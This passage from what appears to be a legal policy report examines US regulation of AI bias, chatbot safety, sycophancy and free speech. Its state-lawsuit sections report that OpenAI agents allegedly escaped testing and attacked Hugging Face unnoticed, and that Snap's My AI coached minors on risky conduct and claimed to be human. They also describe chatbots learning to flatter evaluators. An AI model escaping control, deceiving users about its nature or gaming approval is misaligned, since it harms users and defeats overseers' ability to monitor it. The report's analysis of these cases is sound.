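The order suspended Colorado's deadline for answering the complaint, so the state has not defended the law in court. Judging by the law's exemption for self-testing, the state might have argued that discrimination is often an error that a company can find and fix. The National Consumer Law Center made the same argument to the FTC. If that argument is right, Colorado was asking companies to improve their results rather than falsify them.

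Whether that is right depends on what "accurate" is measured against. Suppose 100 people from Group A and 100 from Group B apply for a job, and the employer uses software to decide whom to interview. The software learned from the employer's past hiring decisions and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. In Group A, 50 people score at least 70 and another 10 score in the 60s. In Group B, 30 score at least 70 and another 20 score in the 60s.

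If the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70, it selects 50 percent of Group A and 30 percent of Group B. The ratio of Group B's rate to Group A's is 0.60. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is evidence of disparate impact. If the employer lowers the cut-off to 60 for everyone, the rates become 60 and 50 percent, and the ratio rises to 0.83.

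For simplicity, this example assumes that past managers would have picked everyone who scores at least 70 and nobody else. It also assumes that all of those people would do the job well and that nobody scoring below 60 would. Only the performance of the 30 people who score in between is uncertain. Perhaps past managers unfairly overlooked people like them, particularly in Group B, and 22 of the 30 would do well, or perhaps the managers were mostly right and only 8 would.

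| | Cut-off of 70 | Cut-off of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A selected | 50% | 60% |
| Group B selected | 30% | 50% |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Matches past managers' decisions | 100% | 85% |
| Matches job performance if 22 of the 30 would do well | 89% | 96% |
| Matches job performance if 8 of the 30 would do well | 96% | 89% |

Lowering the cut-off makes the software less accurate when measured against the employer's records. That fits the Justice Department's complaint about "false results", because the employer has moved away from what the data predicted to narrow a gap between groups. But if the managers were unfair, the records are wrong. In that case, as the civil rights groups would say, the original result is false and the lower cut-off corrects it.

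Each side can be right about a different employer. The ratio cannot show which kind of employer this is, because it is 0.60 at the original cut-off in both cases. The records cannot show it either, because the employer never hired anyone like the 30 people in the middle and so does not know how they would have performed. It could find out by giving every applicant a sample of the work or by hiring some of the 30 on trial.

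The employer might instead lower the cut-off only for Group B. It would then select 50 percent of each group, and if 17 of the 22 overlooked applicants were in Group B, its choices would match job performance 96 percent of the time, the same as with a cut-off of 60 for everyone. But in 1991 Congress banned different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests. Separate cut-offs are the closest match to the "demographic calibration" that the Justice Department fears, and SB 24-205 did not call for them. xAI itself pointed out that the act did not restrict a developer's ability to comply with federal law.

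Lowering the cut-off for everyone is lawful but means 30 more interviews. It changes how the employer uses the scores but leaves the software's output unchanged, so an applicant who scored 65 still has a score of 65.

### Can the FTC Act override a law like Colorado's?

Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law. If secretly steering an AI system is deceptive, as the FTC argues, a state law that requires steering might conflict with Section 5. Neither xAI nor the Justice Department made this argument in the Colorado case, and it has serious problems under each doctrine that might support it.

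The simplest is express preemption, where Congress writes into a statute that it overrides state law. Section 5 contains no such provision.

A federal statute also overrides a state law if a company cannot obey both. A developer could obey both by adjusting its hiring software to comply with Colorado's law and disclosing the adjustment to its customers. SB 24-205 required part of that disclosure, since developers had to document their efforts against discrimination for the businesses using their systems. The FTC might want a more prominent notice, but Colorado did not forbid one. Federal and state law would conflict in this way only if a state required companies to make their systems less accurate and also to hide it.

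That leaves obstacle preemption, under which federal law overrides a state law that obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The Supreme Court restated this test in *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline Co.* (1988), when it struck down a Michigan law that required gas companies to get state approval before issuing certain securities. In that case, Congress had given a federal agency exclusive authority over the rates and facilities of interstate gas companies, but it has never given the FTC exclusive authority over consumer protection, let alone discrimination. Ferguson's support for obstacle preemption is also awkward because he once called the doctrine incoherent.

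The relevant purpose is also Congress's, not the president's. Trump's executive order asked Congress to enact a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. Congress wrote liability for disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, in the same statute that banned separate cut-offs. It would be strange for a court to conclude that Congress regards a state's version of that liability as an obstacle to honest commerce.

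The FTC cannot solve these problems by issuing a policy statement. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's opinion that its drug-labelling rules preempted state lawsuits.

To rule for the FTC on the ground that a company could not obey both laws, a court would need to find all of the following:

1. Buyers of the AI system reasonably believed that its maker had not adjusted it to avoid discrimination, and this mattered to them.
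2. The state law required an adjustment, and did not merely encourage one.
3. The adjustment made the system's output less accurate, measured against something more reliable than past decisions that may have been skewed.
4. No disclosure that the state allowed would have corrected the buyers' belief.

The first finding would be hard to make about hiring software. The buyer is an employer subject to discrimination law, and it may have chosen the product because the developer tested it for bias. The second would be even harder to make under SB 26-189, because Colorado no longer requires AI companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The FTC would have to argue that the state's general anti-discrimination laws force companies to falsify their systems' results. Those laws also apply to employers who sort applications by hand, so the FTC's theory would let employers escape part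 of them by using software.

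## State actions over unsafe and flattering chatbots

State attorneys general of both parties have also applied consumer law to the question of how far a chatbot should please its users and when it should protect or warn them. This question of values does not divide Republicans from Democrats. Several attorneys general have sued Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, over its chatbot My AI. Snap launched My AI in 2023 and markets it as a friend. The chatbot runs on OpenAI's technology.

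### What Snap promised about My AI

Utah filed the first of these suits, against Snap, in June 2025. In its *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025), the Utah Division of Consumer Protection quoted Snap's assurance that its chatbot, My AI, was "designed with safety in mind". Snap had also told a Senate committee that it programmed My AI to follow Snapchat's Community Guidelines, which prohibit sexual content and illegal activities, and "to consider a Snapchatter's age group in its responses".

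The complaint compares these assurances with test conversations. In March 2023, *The Washington Post* reported that My AI had advised a 15-year-old test account on hiding alcohol and drugs from a parent, and had given a 13-year-old account suggestions for a sexual encounter with an adult. Utah's investigators later found that My AI coached a 15-year-old account on flirting with an adult teacher. It also kept chatting with a user who claimed to be eight, although Snap's minimum age is 13.

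"Designed with safety in mind" describes an intention, so it can be true even if the product is unsafe. The claim about age groups is easier to test. Coaching a 15-year-old to flirt with a teacher is hard to reconcile with that claim. The conversation with the supposed eight-year-old is weaker evidence, since Snap may have meant the age on the account rather than one a user types. Utah must also prove that the claims reached consumers. Few parents read a company's written answers to a Senate committee, though Utah says Snap repeated the message across its app.

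Snap warned users, in what Utah calls fine print, that My AI's answers could be "biased", "misleading" and "harmful". A pop-up disclaimer also appeared when someone first opened the chatbot, but investigators could bypass it by restarting the app. Under the FTC's 1983 test, such warnings may not correct a prominent promise of safety.

Utah also quoted a claim the chatbot made about itself, when it told a test account posing as a 15-year-old, "I'm safe to use". Snap could object that nobody at the company wrote the sentence, but a parent might reasonably treat it like an assurance from a shop assistant.

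In a second count, Utah alleges that Snap acted unconscionably by launching a product with known risks, without adequate testing, to increase use and profit. This count does not depend on any promise. Utah supports it partly by citing the state's public policy against sexual exploitation and pornography. Congress barred the FTC in 1994 from basing an unfairness case mainly on public policy.

### The other suits against Snap

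Three more states have since sued Snap under their own consumer statutes.

| State | Filed | My AI's part in the case |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | February 2026 | One reason the app's age ratings are deceptive |
| Arkansas | Summer 2026 | An "untested" chatbot on an app marketed as "family-friendly" |
| West Virginia | November 2026 | A rushed launch to minors by a company that misled families about safety |

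Texas built its case around a form that asks developers how much profanity, sexual content, drug use and mature material their apps contain. Apple requests this information, and Snap answered "infrequent/mild" in each category, which gave Snapchat a "12+" rating. In its *Plaintiff’s Original Petition* (2026), Texas argues that My AI is one of several features that make this rating deceptive. The only test of My AI that the petition describes publicly is the *Post*'s, which was almost three years old by then.

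Because Snap itself described the material as "infrequent" and "mild", Texas does not need its own theory of what a 13-year-old should see. "Infrequent" is a claim about a rate, but the public petition mostly lists examples that an investigator found while using a 13-year-old's account. Missouri had a similar problem when it relied on one answer from each chatbot. Texas would have a stronger case if it counted how often such material appears in an ordinary hour of use.

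Snap could fix a misleading age rating by choosing a higher one, without changing My AI, but Arkansas wants more than that. The Arkansas Attorney General's *Attorney General Griffin Sues Snap, Inc. for Putting Minors at Risk* describes claims of unconscionable as well as deceptive practices, and of public nuisance. The state wants age verification, parental controls that children cannot override and "fundamental architectural changes" to the most dangerous features, according to the Lanier Law Firm, which represents it.

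West Virginia's complaint alleges that Snap's chatbot, My AI, denied being an AI and claimed to be a real 25-year-old man in reported tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026). A chatbot's claim to be human is false, whatever one's views on raising children or on what chatbots should discuss with teenagers.

Snap sued in federal court to stop Utah. It argued in its complaint that Utah was violating its First Amendment rights and that the features at issue were "squarely within the bounds of Section 230" (Snap, 2025). The Section 230 argument is harder to make for My AI than for videos that other users post, because Snap's own product generates the chatbot's answers.

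Judge Jill Parrish dismissed Snap's suit against Utah on 24 March 2026 to avoid interfering with the state's case against Snap, according to Bloomberg Government's *Utah Wins Dismissal of Snapchat Suit Over Age-Check Enforcement* (2026). MLex's *US judge dismisses Snap lawsuit against Utah over child safety enforcement* (2026) reported that she found Utah had not sued in bad faith. Courts were less favorable to Texas and Missouri over their investigations of Media Matters, partly because their attorneys general had announced that they were responding to the group's speech. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether Snap's claims about My AI were deceptive.

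### Ferguson's objection to the federal complaint

The FTC had investigated My AI before any of these states sued. On 16 January 2025, days before President Trump took office, it announced that it had referred a complaint against Snap to the Justice Department. The three Democratic commissioners voted for the referral and the two Republicans did not attend the meeting, according to MediaPost's *Snap's My AI Poses Risk To Young Users, FTC Alleges*. Snap said the complaint "fails to identify any tangible harm", PYMNTS's *Divided FTC Refers Complaint Against Snap’s AI Chatbot to Justice Department* reported.

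Ferguson, one of the absent Republicans, called the meeting "farcical" in his one-page *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) and promised to explain his legal objections more fully if the Justice Department filed the case. Eighteen months later, he voted for the steering proposal.

Moriarty's charge that Ferguson was inconsistent depends on the federal complaint having resembled the states' cases. Moriarty places those cases at around the same time as the referral, but the first came five months after the referral and the Arkansas suit more than a year after, so they may not reflect what the FTC's unpublished complaint contained. Ferguson quoted only the complaint's allegation that My AI caused "risks and harms" to young users, which sounds more like unfairness than deception.

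If the complaint rested on unfairness, Ferguson could consistently reject it for lack of proven injury and still support cases over false claims about AI. If it alleged that Snap had falsely called My AI safe, his position is much weaker, because it is not obvious that the First Amendment would protect an express assurance of safety but not an inferred promise of accuracy.

The 2026 proposal also warns that companies can break the law by misrepresenting how often their systems make mistakes. A false assurance of safety is a similar claim, so the warning could apply to Snap's My AI. The chatbot would not be a case of steering, since nobody alleges that Snap trained it to give children bad advice.

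### California's suit against OpenAI

California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI also relies on consumer law, but it concerns AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing in July, not flattery or what chatbots tell children. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) summarised the unfair competition claim as an accusation of "deceptive safety claims".

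According to the complaint, OpenAI assured customers and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The state alleges that OpenAI missed signs that its agents had escaped, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and has since admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Investigators can check these assurances against OpenAI's records, much as the FTC used test results to check IntelliVision's claim of zero bias.

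The deception is hard to connect to the damage. Hugging Face suffered the attack whether or not it believed OpenAI's statements about its testing, and a customer who uses ChatGPT to write emails may never have read those statements. The public nuisance claim avoids this problem because it concerns the danger to the public and does not require that a customer was misled.

### The letter on "sycophantic and delusional" outputs

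In a letter dated 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general complained to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character.AI, about chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. Dave Sunday, a Republican, led the group, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* lists Letitia James, a New York Democrat, and James Uthmeier, a Florida Republican, among the signers. Two days after the date of the letter, Trump signed his order against state AI laws.

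According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), the letter calls an output sycophantic when a model single-mindedly pursues human approval, for example by tailoring its answers to exploit the people who evaluate it. Training on feedback can cause this. If the people comparing two answers tend to prefer the one that agrees with them, the developer rewards agreement, and the model learns to agree even when the user is wrong.

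The attorneys general invoked state-law duties to warn users of risks and to avoid marketing defective products, rather than relying on any company's promise of candour. They called sycophantic and delusional outputs "dark patterns", a term for designs that manipulate users. Inside Investigator reported that they also threatened civil and criminal action. They wanted companies to comply with these laws when designing chatbots and to keep monitoring the chatbots after release. Storyboard18's *State Attorneys General warn AI giants to fix "delusional" chatbot outputs* (2025) describes the letter as calling for internal and external safeguards.

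"Dark pattern" is an awkward label for flattery. The term usually refers to a design, such as a hidden cancellation button, that gets people to do what they would otherwise avoid. Flattery could work that way if a company kept it because it made people use the product longer. But a model can also learn to flatter by accident, and some users ask for flattery.

### When flattery is a defect

Suppose a user sends a chatbot these four messages on different days:

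- "I feel fine, so I've stopped taking my heart medicine. Good idea?"
- "My neighbour's headlights are sending me coded messages. You see it too, don't you?"
- "I'm leaving my job to write a novel. Tell me I'm doing the right thing."
- "I wrote this poem for my mother's birthday. Isn't it lovely?"

A chatbot that warmly agrees in all of these cases is being sycophantic each time. An official could object to the first two answers on medical or factual grounds. The answer about the poem is harder to object to, because many people would think a frank critique unkind, and a daughter who wants encouragement and gets it has not bought a defective product. The novelist's case is harder still, because one adviser would ask about savings and another would admire the courage, and choosing between them depends on how much weight to give security against ambition.

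If a company advertised "brutally honest feedback", an investigator could compare all four answers with that promise. Without such a promise, the investigator has to decide how honest a chatbot should be and how much it should defer to an adult who knows what she wants.

People also disagree about how chatbots should protect children. In its complaint, Utah objects that Snap's My AI gave detailed answers about getting pregnant to accounts with stated ages of 10 and 12. Those answers included advice on timing sex to conceive, which almost nobody would defend. But parents disagree about whether a chatbot should explain to a 12-year-old how pregnancy happens or tell her to ask an adult. That disagreement remains even if Snap's guidelines settle what the company promised.

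The letter could also conflict with the FTC's proposal on steering. To satisfy the attorneys general, a company might train its chatbot to challenge users who asked only for support, which means pursuing an objective those users did not set. The FTC could reply that people expect accuracy, so correcting the man who stopped his medicine gives him a better answer, but that argument doesn't work for the poem. The company could satisfy both sets of officials by telling users clearly that the chatbot will sometimes disagree with them.

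Flattery can also produce political slant. A chatbot that agrees with everyone would praise Trump to his supporters and criticise him to his opponents. Its answers might look balanced on average, but each user would get a one-sided account.

### Does evidence of injury justify different treatment?

The attorneys general linked chatbots to a murder-suicide in Connecticut and two suicides by teenagers, according to MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech*. Those deaths are plainly substantial injuries. Missouri's attorney general named nobody injured by a low ranking for Trump, and annoyance at a chatbot's politics probably would not qualify as a substantial injury.

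The evidence on safety still has gaps. A chatbot's involvement in a death does not prove that it caused the death, especially if the person was already in crisis. The published passages about My AI in the original Utah complaint and the Texas petition describe conversations with test accounts, not a child who was harmed by following its advice. But under Section 5, a practice that is *likely* to cause substantial injury can be unfair, so the FTC would not have to wait for a child to act on such advice.

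Counting a suicide as a harm requires no political theory. But an official cannot call a chatbot's political slant an injury without deciding which lawful opinions people ought to hold, because the supposed harm is that users came to hold such opinions. The same problem arises if someone argues that a slight slant, repeated to hundreds of millions of users, harms a country more than a few terrible conversations do.

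Children are also less able to avoid the injury. They may not recognise bad advice, and Utah alleges that users could not remove My AI from the app. An adult who dislikes a chatbot's politics can try another, if the slant is noticeable.

These differences justify treating the two kinds of case differently under unfairness, where injury is part of the test, but not under deception. As Texas notes in its petition, it does not have to prove harm to consumers to win, although harm can affect the penalty. If Snap is liable for falsely calling a chatbot safe, another company should be liable for falsely calling one neutral, as long as the claim is equally clear and matters to customers.

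A chatbot can also injure consumers when the subject is political. For example, one that gives voters the wrong election date could cause them to miss the vote, and an official of either party could prove the mistake by checking the date.

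## What the First Amendment allows

The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge "the freedom of speech", and the Supreme Court applies it to many false statements. Proving that a chatbot gave voters the wrong election date is therefore not enough to let the government punish the company. Section 5 and the state consumer statutes are subject to this limit, and how much it restricts them depends largely on whether the government is challenging the company's advertisement or the chatbot's answer.

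### Advertisements and other speech

Governments have the most freedom to regulate commercial speech, which the Supreme Court has described as speech that does "no more than propose a commercial transaction". Under the Court's *Central Hudson* decision (1980), governments may ban commercial speech that is misleading or promotes something illegal. They may restrict truthful advertising only if the restriction directly serves a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. A false claim of "zero gender or racial bias" on a software company's website therefore has no constitutional protection.

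Outside advertising, the Constitution usually protects even a deliberate lie. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he had received the Congressional Medal of Honor. A federal law made that lie a crime. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the law and refused to recognise a general First Amendment exception for false statements.

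ICLE infers that a rule against false chatbot answers would face strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which few laws survive. This slightly overstates the decision, because only four justices applied that test. Two others who voted to strike down the law used a more lenient one. But all six agreed that governments cannot punish speech solely because it is false. Governments can still punish particular kinds of harmful lies, such as fraud, defamation and perjury.

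A chatbot's answer is not advertising just because customers pay for it, in the same way that a novel is not advertising just because it is sold. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, a think tank's response to the FTC, accept an exception for hidden sponsorship. If a chatbot recommends a product because of an undisclosed payment, the FTC may treat the recommendation as deceptive advertising, as it has long done with paid search results.

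They also object to the FTC's statement that a company's motives are irrelevant, because courts consider economic motive when they decide whether speech is commercial. But they confuse the motive for slanting a model with the motive for advertising it. A developer that slants its model for political reasons might still advertise it to make money, and that advertisement would be commercial speech.

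### Editorial choices and government attempts to correct them

The closest Supreme Court precedent for a dispute over chatbots' politics is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts, and Texas defended its law as a way to correct feeds it thought were skewed against conservatives. The majority reasoned that a platform makes editorial choices when it selects and arranges posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper does. The Court wrote that it was "no job for government" to "un-bias" private expression.

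The Court sent both cases back without striking down either law, because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. The majority also left open whether the First Amendment protects feeds that respond solely to how users behave online. In its comment to the FTC, the ACLU (2026) likewise distinguishes such feeds from those that reflect judgements about content, and it treats developers' rules for their models as protected because the rules reflect such judgements.

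Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about algorithms. In her view, the First Amendment protects a function only if it is "inherently expressive". If people decide to remove posts promoting a particular candidate and build an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out their choice. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also asked whether a human has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it work out what is hateful.

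Barrett's distinction is awkward for the FTC because the constitutional defence is strongest for the deliberate steering that the agency wants to stop. A developer who deliberately trains a model to describe history in a certain way resembles the people who decided which posts to remove. A slant that nobody chose is harder to call anyone's expression, but it is also not deliberate steering.

### Is a model's answer speech?

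Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argue that developers express judgements when they choose a model's training data, the behaviour its training rewards, and the instructions it receives. They add that speech does not need a single clear message to be protected. The Supreme Court gave video games full First Amendment protection in 2011, even though what appears on screen depends on the player's actions.

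ICLE compares chatbots to search engines. One federal court treated Google's rankings as opinions about which pages matter, and another protected the Chinese search engine Baidu's choices about political content. In their *Public Comment* for the Cato Institute, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) say that OpenAI, for example, made an editorial decision about how to talk to people when it reworked a version of ChatGPT that it considered too flattering.

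The First Amendment also protects users' right to receive information. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that without such protection a government could bar chatbots from recognising more than two genders. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) likewise would rather treat outputs as speech than let officials decide which answers AI may give.

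The main argument against First Amendment protection for AI output is that output is not speech unless it reflects a human intention to communicate. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, Megan Garcia's lawyers made this argument in her lawsuit against Character Technologies, which she brought after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of the company's chatbots and killed himself. They cited an old case about a talking cat named Blackie, whose owners did not want to buy a business licence. The court in that case doubted that Blackie had free speech rights.

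The cat is a poor comparison, because the company, not the chatbot, is claiming the right. But Garcia's lawyers had a serious point, since nobody at a developer chooses, or even sees, most of the sentences its model produces. When Google's image generator drew racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers, for example, Google did not intend to make a statement about the German army. An argument based on users' right to receive the output avoids the need to identify a human author.

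Supporters of the FTC's proposal can accept that an AI model's answers are speech and still hold sellers to what they advertise. America First Legal, a conservative group founded by the White House adviser Stephen Miller, urged the agency to adopt the proposal "in full", CyberScoop reported. The group complained that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models treat progressive values as neutral, and it argued that the FTC's authority rests on what a "reasonable consumer" would expect of the product as advertised.

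### What courts have decided so far

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech, according to a news report republished by the Free Speech Center at MTSU, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. She also allowed product liability claims over defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, rather than over the ideas its characters expressed.

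The order drew heavy criticism. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* called its First Amendment analysis "cursory", and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) described it as mistaken. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, law professor Eric Goldman wrote that stringing words together is the definition of speech. He also thought the line between an app's defects and its ideas was illusory. That goes too far for some defects, such as a missing age check, which can be established without reading any conversations. His argument is more persuasive when a chatbot encourages self-harm, because the alleged defect is what the chatbot said.

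Conway also let Garcia pursue a claim under Florida's deceptive practices statute. Garcia had pointed to characters that insisted they were real people and others labelled "Psychologist" or "Therapist". Goldman regards these statements and labels as part of the fiction rather than marketing. His view is plausible for a character in a fantasy story, but a professional title beside a chatbot's name looks more like a description of the service.

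The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the order.

Judges have been clearer about people who use AI to make political content. Federal courts in California in 2025 (*Kohls v. Bonta*) and Hawaii in 2026 (*Babylon Bee v. Lopez*) treated AI-generated political speech as protected, as the ACLU notes. But those cases had an obvious human speaker, and they do not establish who is speaking when a chatbot answers a question about a president. xAI's speech claim against Colorado is still undecided. The issue came up again in October 2026, when a widow told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her lawsuit, which alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University shooting that killed her husband (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

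### Promises about what a product says

Even if a chatbot's answers have full protection, its maker may have advertised them falsely. Szóka and colleagues argue that this rarely helps the government, because the FTC "cannot police claims of accuracy or objectivity without policing accuracy and objectivity". Their best example is from 2004, when the campaign group MoveOn asked the FTC to investigate Fox News's slogan, "Fair and Balanced". The agency's chairman, Timothy Muris, declined because he saw no way to investigate it "without evaluating the content of the news at issue".

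A case about a diabetes book shows how the government can sometimes separate the two. The FTC sued the publisher, Agora, and in 2020 a federal court in Maryland declined to rule on whether the book's treatment worked. Agora was selling a book, not a medicine, so the court left such theories for doctors to debate. But it found that the FTC could challenge two statements in the advertising, which the court could check without deciding how to treat diabetes. Agora had said the method had "nothing to do with changing your diet", although part of it concerned only diet. It had also called the method "scientifically proven" without evidence that anyone had tested it.

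The same approach would work for many claims about chatbots, so the argument from Fox is too broad. A developer's claim about its error rate on a named test concerns accuracy, and an investigator can repeat the test. Muris was also explaining his own agency's restraint, which does not bind a court. But Szóka and colleagues have a stronger argument about vaguer promises. In 2020 a federal appeals court dismissed a false advertising claim by the conservative video producer PragerU, which complained that YouTube had restricted its videos despite claiming to support free speech. The court called YouTube's statements opinion or puffery, and "truth-seeking AI companion" is not much more specific.

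### Where left and right agree about the FTC's proposal

Groups that disagree about much else opposed the FTC's proposal on steering. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which promotes free enterprise, objected on First Amendment grounds, as did the ACLU, the Cato Institute, and ICLE. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked the agency to withdraw the draft. None of these groups thinks AI companies are exempt from consumer law. Those that discuss the agency's proper role would let it pursue specific false claims in marketing, but not decide whether a model's answers lean too far to one side.

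Several groups tested the proposal by applying it to newspapers. Inserra and colleagues asked whether the FTC could act against *The New York Times* because some readers doubt that it prints "all the news that's fit to print". The coalition that includes the Electronic Frontier Foundation imagined an agency ordering a newspaper either to change its editing or to carry a prominent warning about its ideology. The groups also fear how their opponents would use the power. The coalition suggested that a future commission might object to answers about climate science or vaccines, while Inserra and colleagues suggested that one might require answers affirming gender identity.

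The draft's one-sided examples weaken its constitutional position, because courts are especially hostile to rules that single out a viewpoint. The coalition traces the one-sidedness to Trump's order on government purchases of AI, which listed critical race theory and systemic racism among the ideas it opposed. The coalition concedes that the government may choose what it buys, but says it may not impose the same preferences on private customers. More balanced examples would help the FTC answer this objection, but the agency would still have to judge the content of models' output.

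The coalition has a weaker argument that the statement works as a prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before anyone speaks. It relies on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which a Rhode Island commission sent distributors notices that particular books were objectionable. The notices had no legal force, but police followed up on them. The FTC's draft doesn't name any output that a company must remove. A letter to one company about one answer, like Missouri's, would be a closer match to the Rhode Island notices.

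The agreement does not extend to discrimination. The ACLU treats rejecting a job applicant as conduct, whether a person or a program makes the decision. It cites *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), in which the Supreme Court let a city stop a newspaper from sorting job advertisements by sex because the discrimination in hiring was itself illegal. It also cites a 2024 ruling that let a man rejected for more than a hundred jobs sue Workday, whose software had screened his applications.

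Inserra and colleagues reply that laws like Colorado's restrict speech because they prohibit certain outputs. They attribute the contested standard to SB 26-189, although that law dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The ACLU has the better argument about software that sorts applicants, because an employer using it is making a decision, not publishing an opinion. The free speech objection is stronger if a state's rule leads a developer to retrain a general model that also answers questions about history.

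### When the government can require a label

The FTC says companies can avoid liability by disclosing their objectives. But making a company say something also restricts its freedom of speech, and the rules depend on what the company must say.

The most lenient rule comes from *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they would still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to mention those costs. Under this rule, governments may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product or service if the requirement reasonably relates to the government's purpose and is not unduly burdensome.

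In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply that rule to centres that discourage abortion. California had required licensed centres to tell women that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortions. That information was accurate, but it concerned the state's services and included abortion, which the Court called "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that later decisions have left the boundary unclear. The federal appeals court for the western states upheld a notice about radiation from mobile phones, but courts have rejected cancer warnings about chemicals whose dangers scientists dispute. In 2024 the same appeals court blocked a law that required social media companies to report how they handled topics such as hate speech and misinformation. Sokhansanj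 and Arnold suggest that judges are more comfortable with labels that explain how a product works than with those that undercut the seller's message.

A California law on AI training data is now testing this distinction. It requires developers to publish a summary of their data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains personal information. xAI sued, claiming the state was trying to influence its models' views. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he held that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. He found nothing in the law that aimed to change the models' answers.

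Bernal still applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test because California was not correcting a misleading advertisement. He saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. xAI appealed, and in July the Knight Institute argued in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) brief for greater transparency about such systems.

Suppose the FTC told a developer of hiring software to display the notice "This model prioritises fairness over accuracy." The meanings of "fairness" and "accuracy" are both disputed, though the notice is worded as a fact about the product. It would be false for the employer in the earlier example, whose past managers had overlooked good applicants. Lowering the cut-off there narrowed the gap between groups and also improved predictions of job performance. The notice would also make the developer disparage its own product in the government's terms. In 2015, a federal appeals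 court rejected regulators' similar requirement that companies state that their products had not been found "conflict free".

The FTC could reasonably reply that it would not force anyone to display this notice, because a company could instead change its advertising or its model, or write its own disclosure. *Zauderer* itself involved correcting a misleading advertisement. This reply would work against a developer that had advertised "accuracy above all" while its own tests showed that it had sacrificed some accuracy. The reply is much weaker if the FTC has only inferred a promise from the phrase "thinking partner".

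A safer notice would read: "We adjusted this model to narrow gaps in selection rates between groups. In our tests, its accuracy fell from 91 to 88 percent." Supporters and opponents of the adjustment could both accept these sentences, provided the notice also explained what the tests measured.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation suggest requiring developers to publish their system prompts, since the text already exists and publishing it doesn't require anyone to declare a belief. They cite a 2026 study in which 89 percent of participants supported some transparency of this kind. Publishing the prompts would expose an instruction to praise a politician, but not a preference the model acquired in training.

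### Seven claims, from easiest to hardest to punish

Suppose a company sells a chatbot by monthly subscription. The first five claims below appear in its advertising, and the last two are answers from the chatbot.

1. "Our system prompt does not mention any politician." In fact, the prompt tells the model to praise a particular senator. The FTC could punish this claim, because it is a factual statement about the product and an investigator can disprove it by reading the prompt.
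2. "Independent tests found no political slant." Nobody ran any tests. The FTC could punish this too, as it could Agora's "scientifically proven". It would not have to decide what counts as slant.
3. "We recommend the hotels that suit you best." A hotel chain pays to appear first. This is hidden advertising, and the First Amendment would not protect it.
4. "Our chatbot does not favour either party." If the company had secretly instructed the model to favour one, the FTC would have a good case. If the only evidence were a set of lopsided answers, the agency would have to choose a standard of balance, and a court might see the problem that Muris saw with Fox.
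5. "Your truth-seeking companion." This is probably puffery, although a specific promise elsewhere in the advertisement could give it a more definite meaning.
6. "The American Civil War ended in 1875." It ended in 1865, but after *Alvarez* the government could not punish the answer merely for being wrong. A wrong election date is a closer case. The Supreme Court accepted in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about how to vote, but a chatbot's accidental error involves no such intention.
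7. "The New Deal prolonged the Great Depression." Economists and historians disagree about this, so to punish the answer the government would need an official view of the 1930s. The First Amendment would protect the company even if it had trained the model to say so, but not if it had told customers that it had given the model no such training.

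## European Union rules on misleading and manipulative AI

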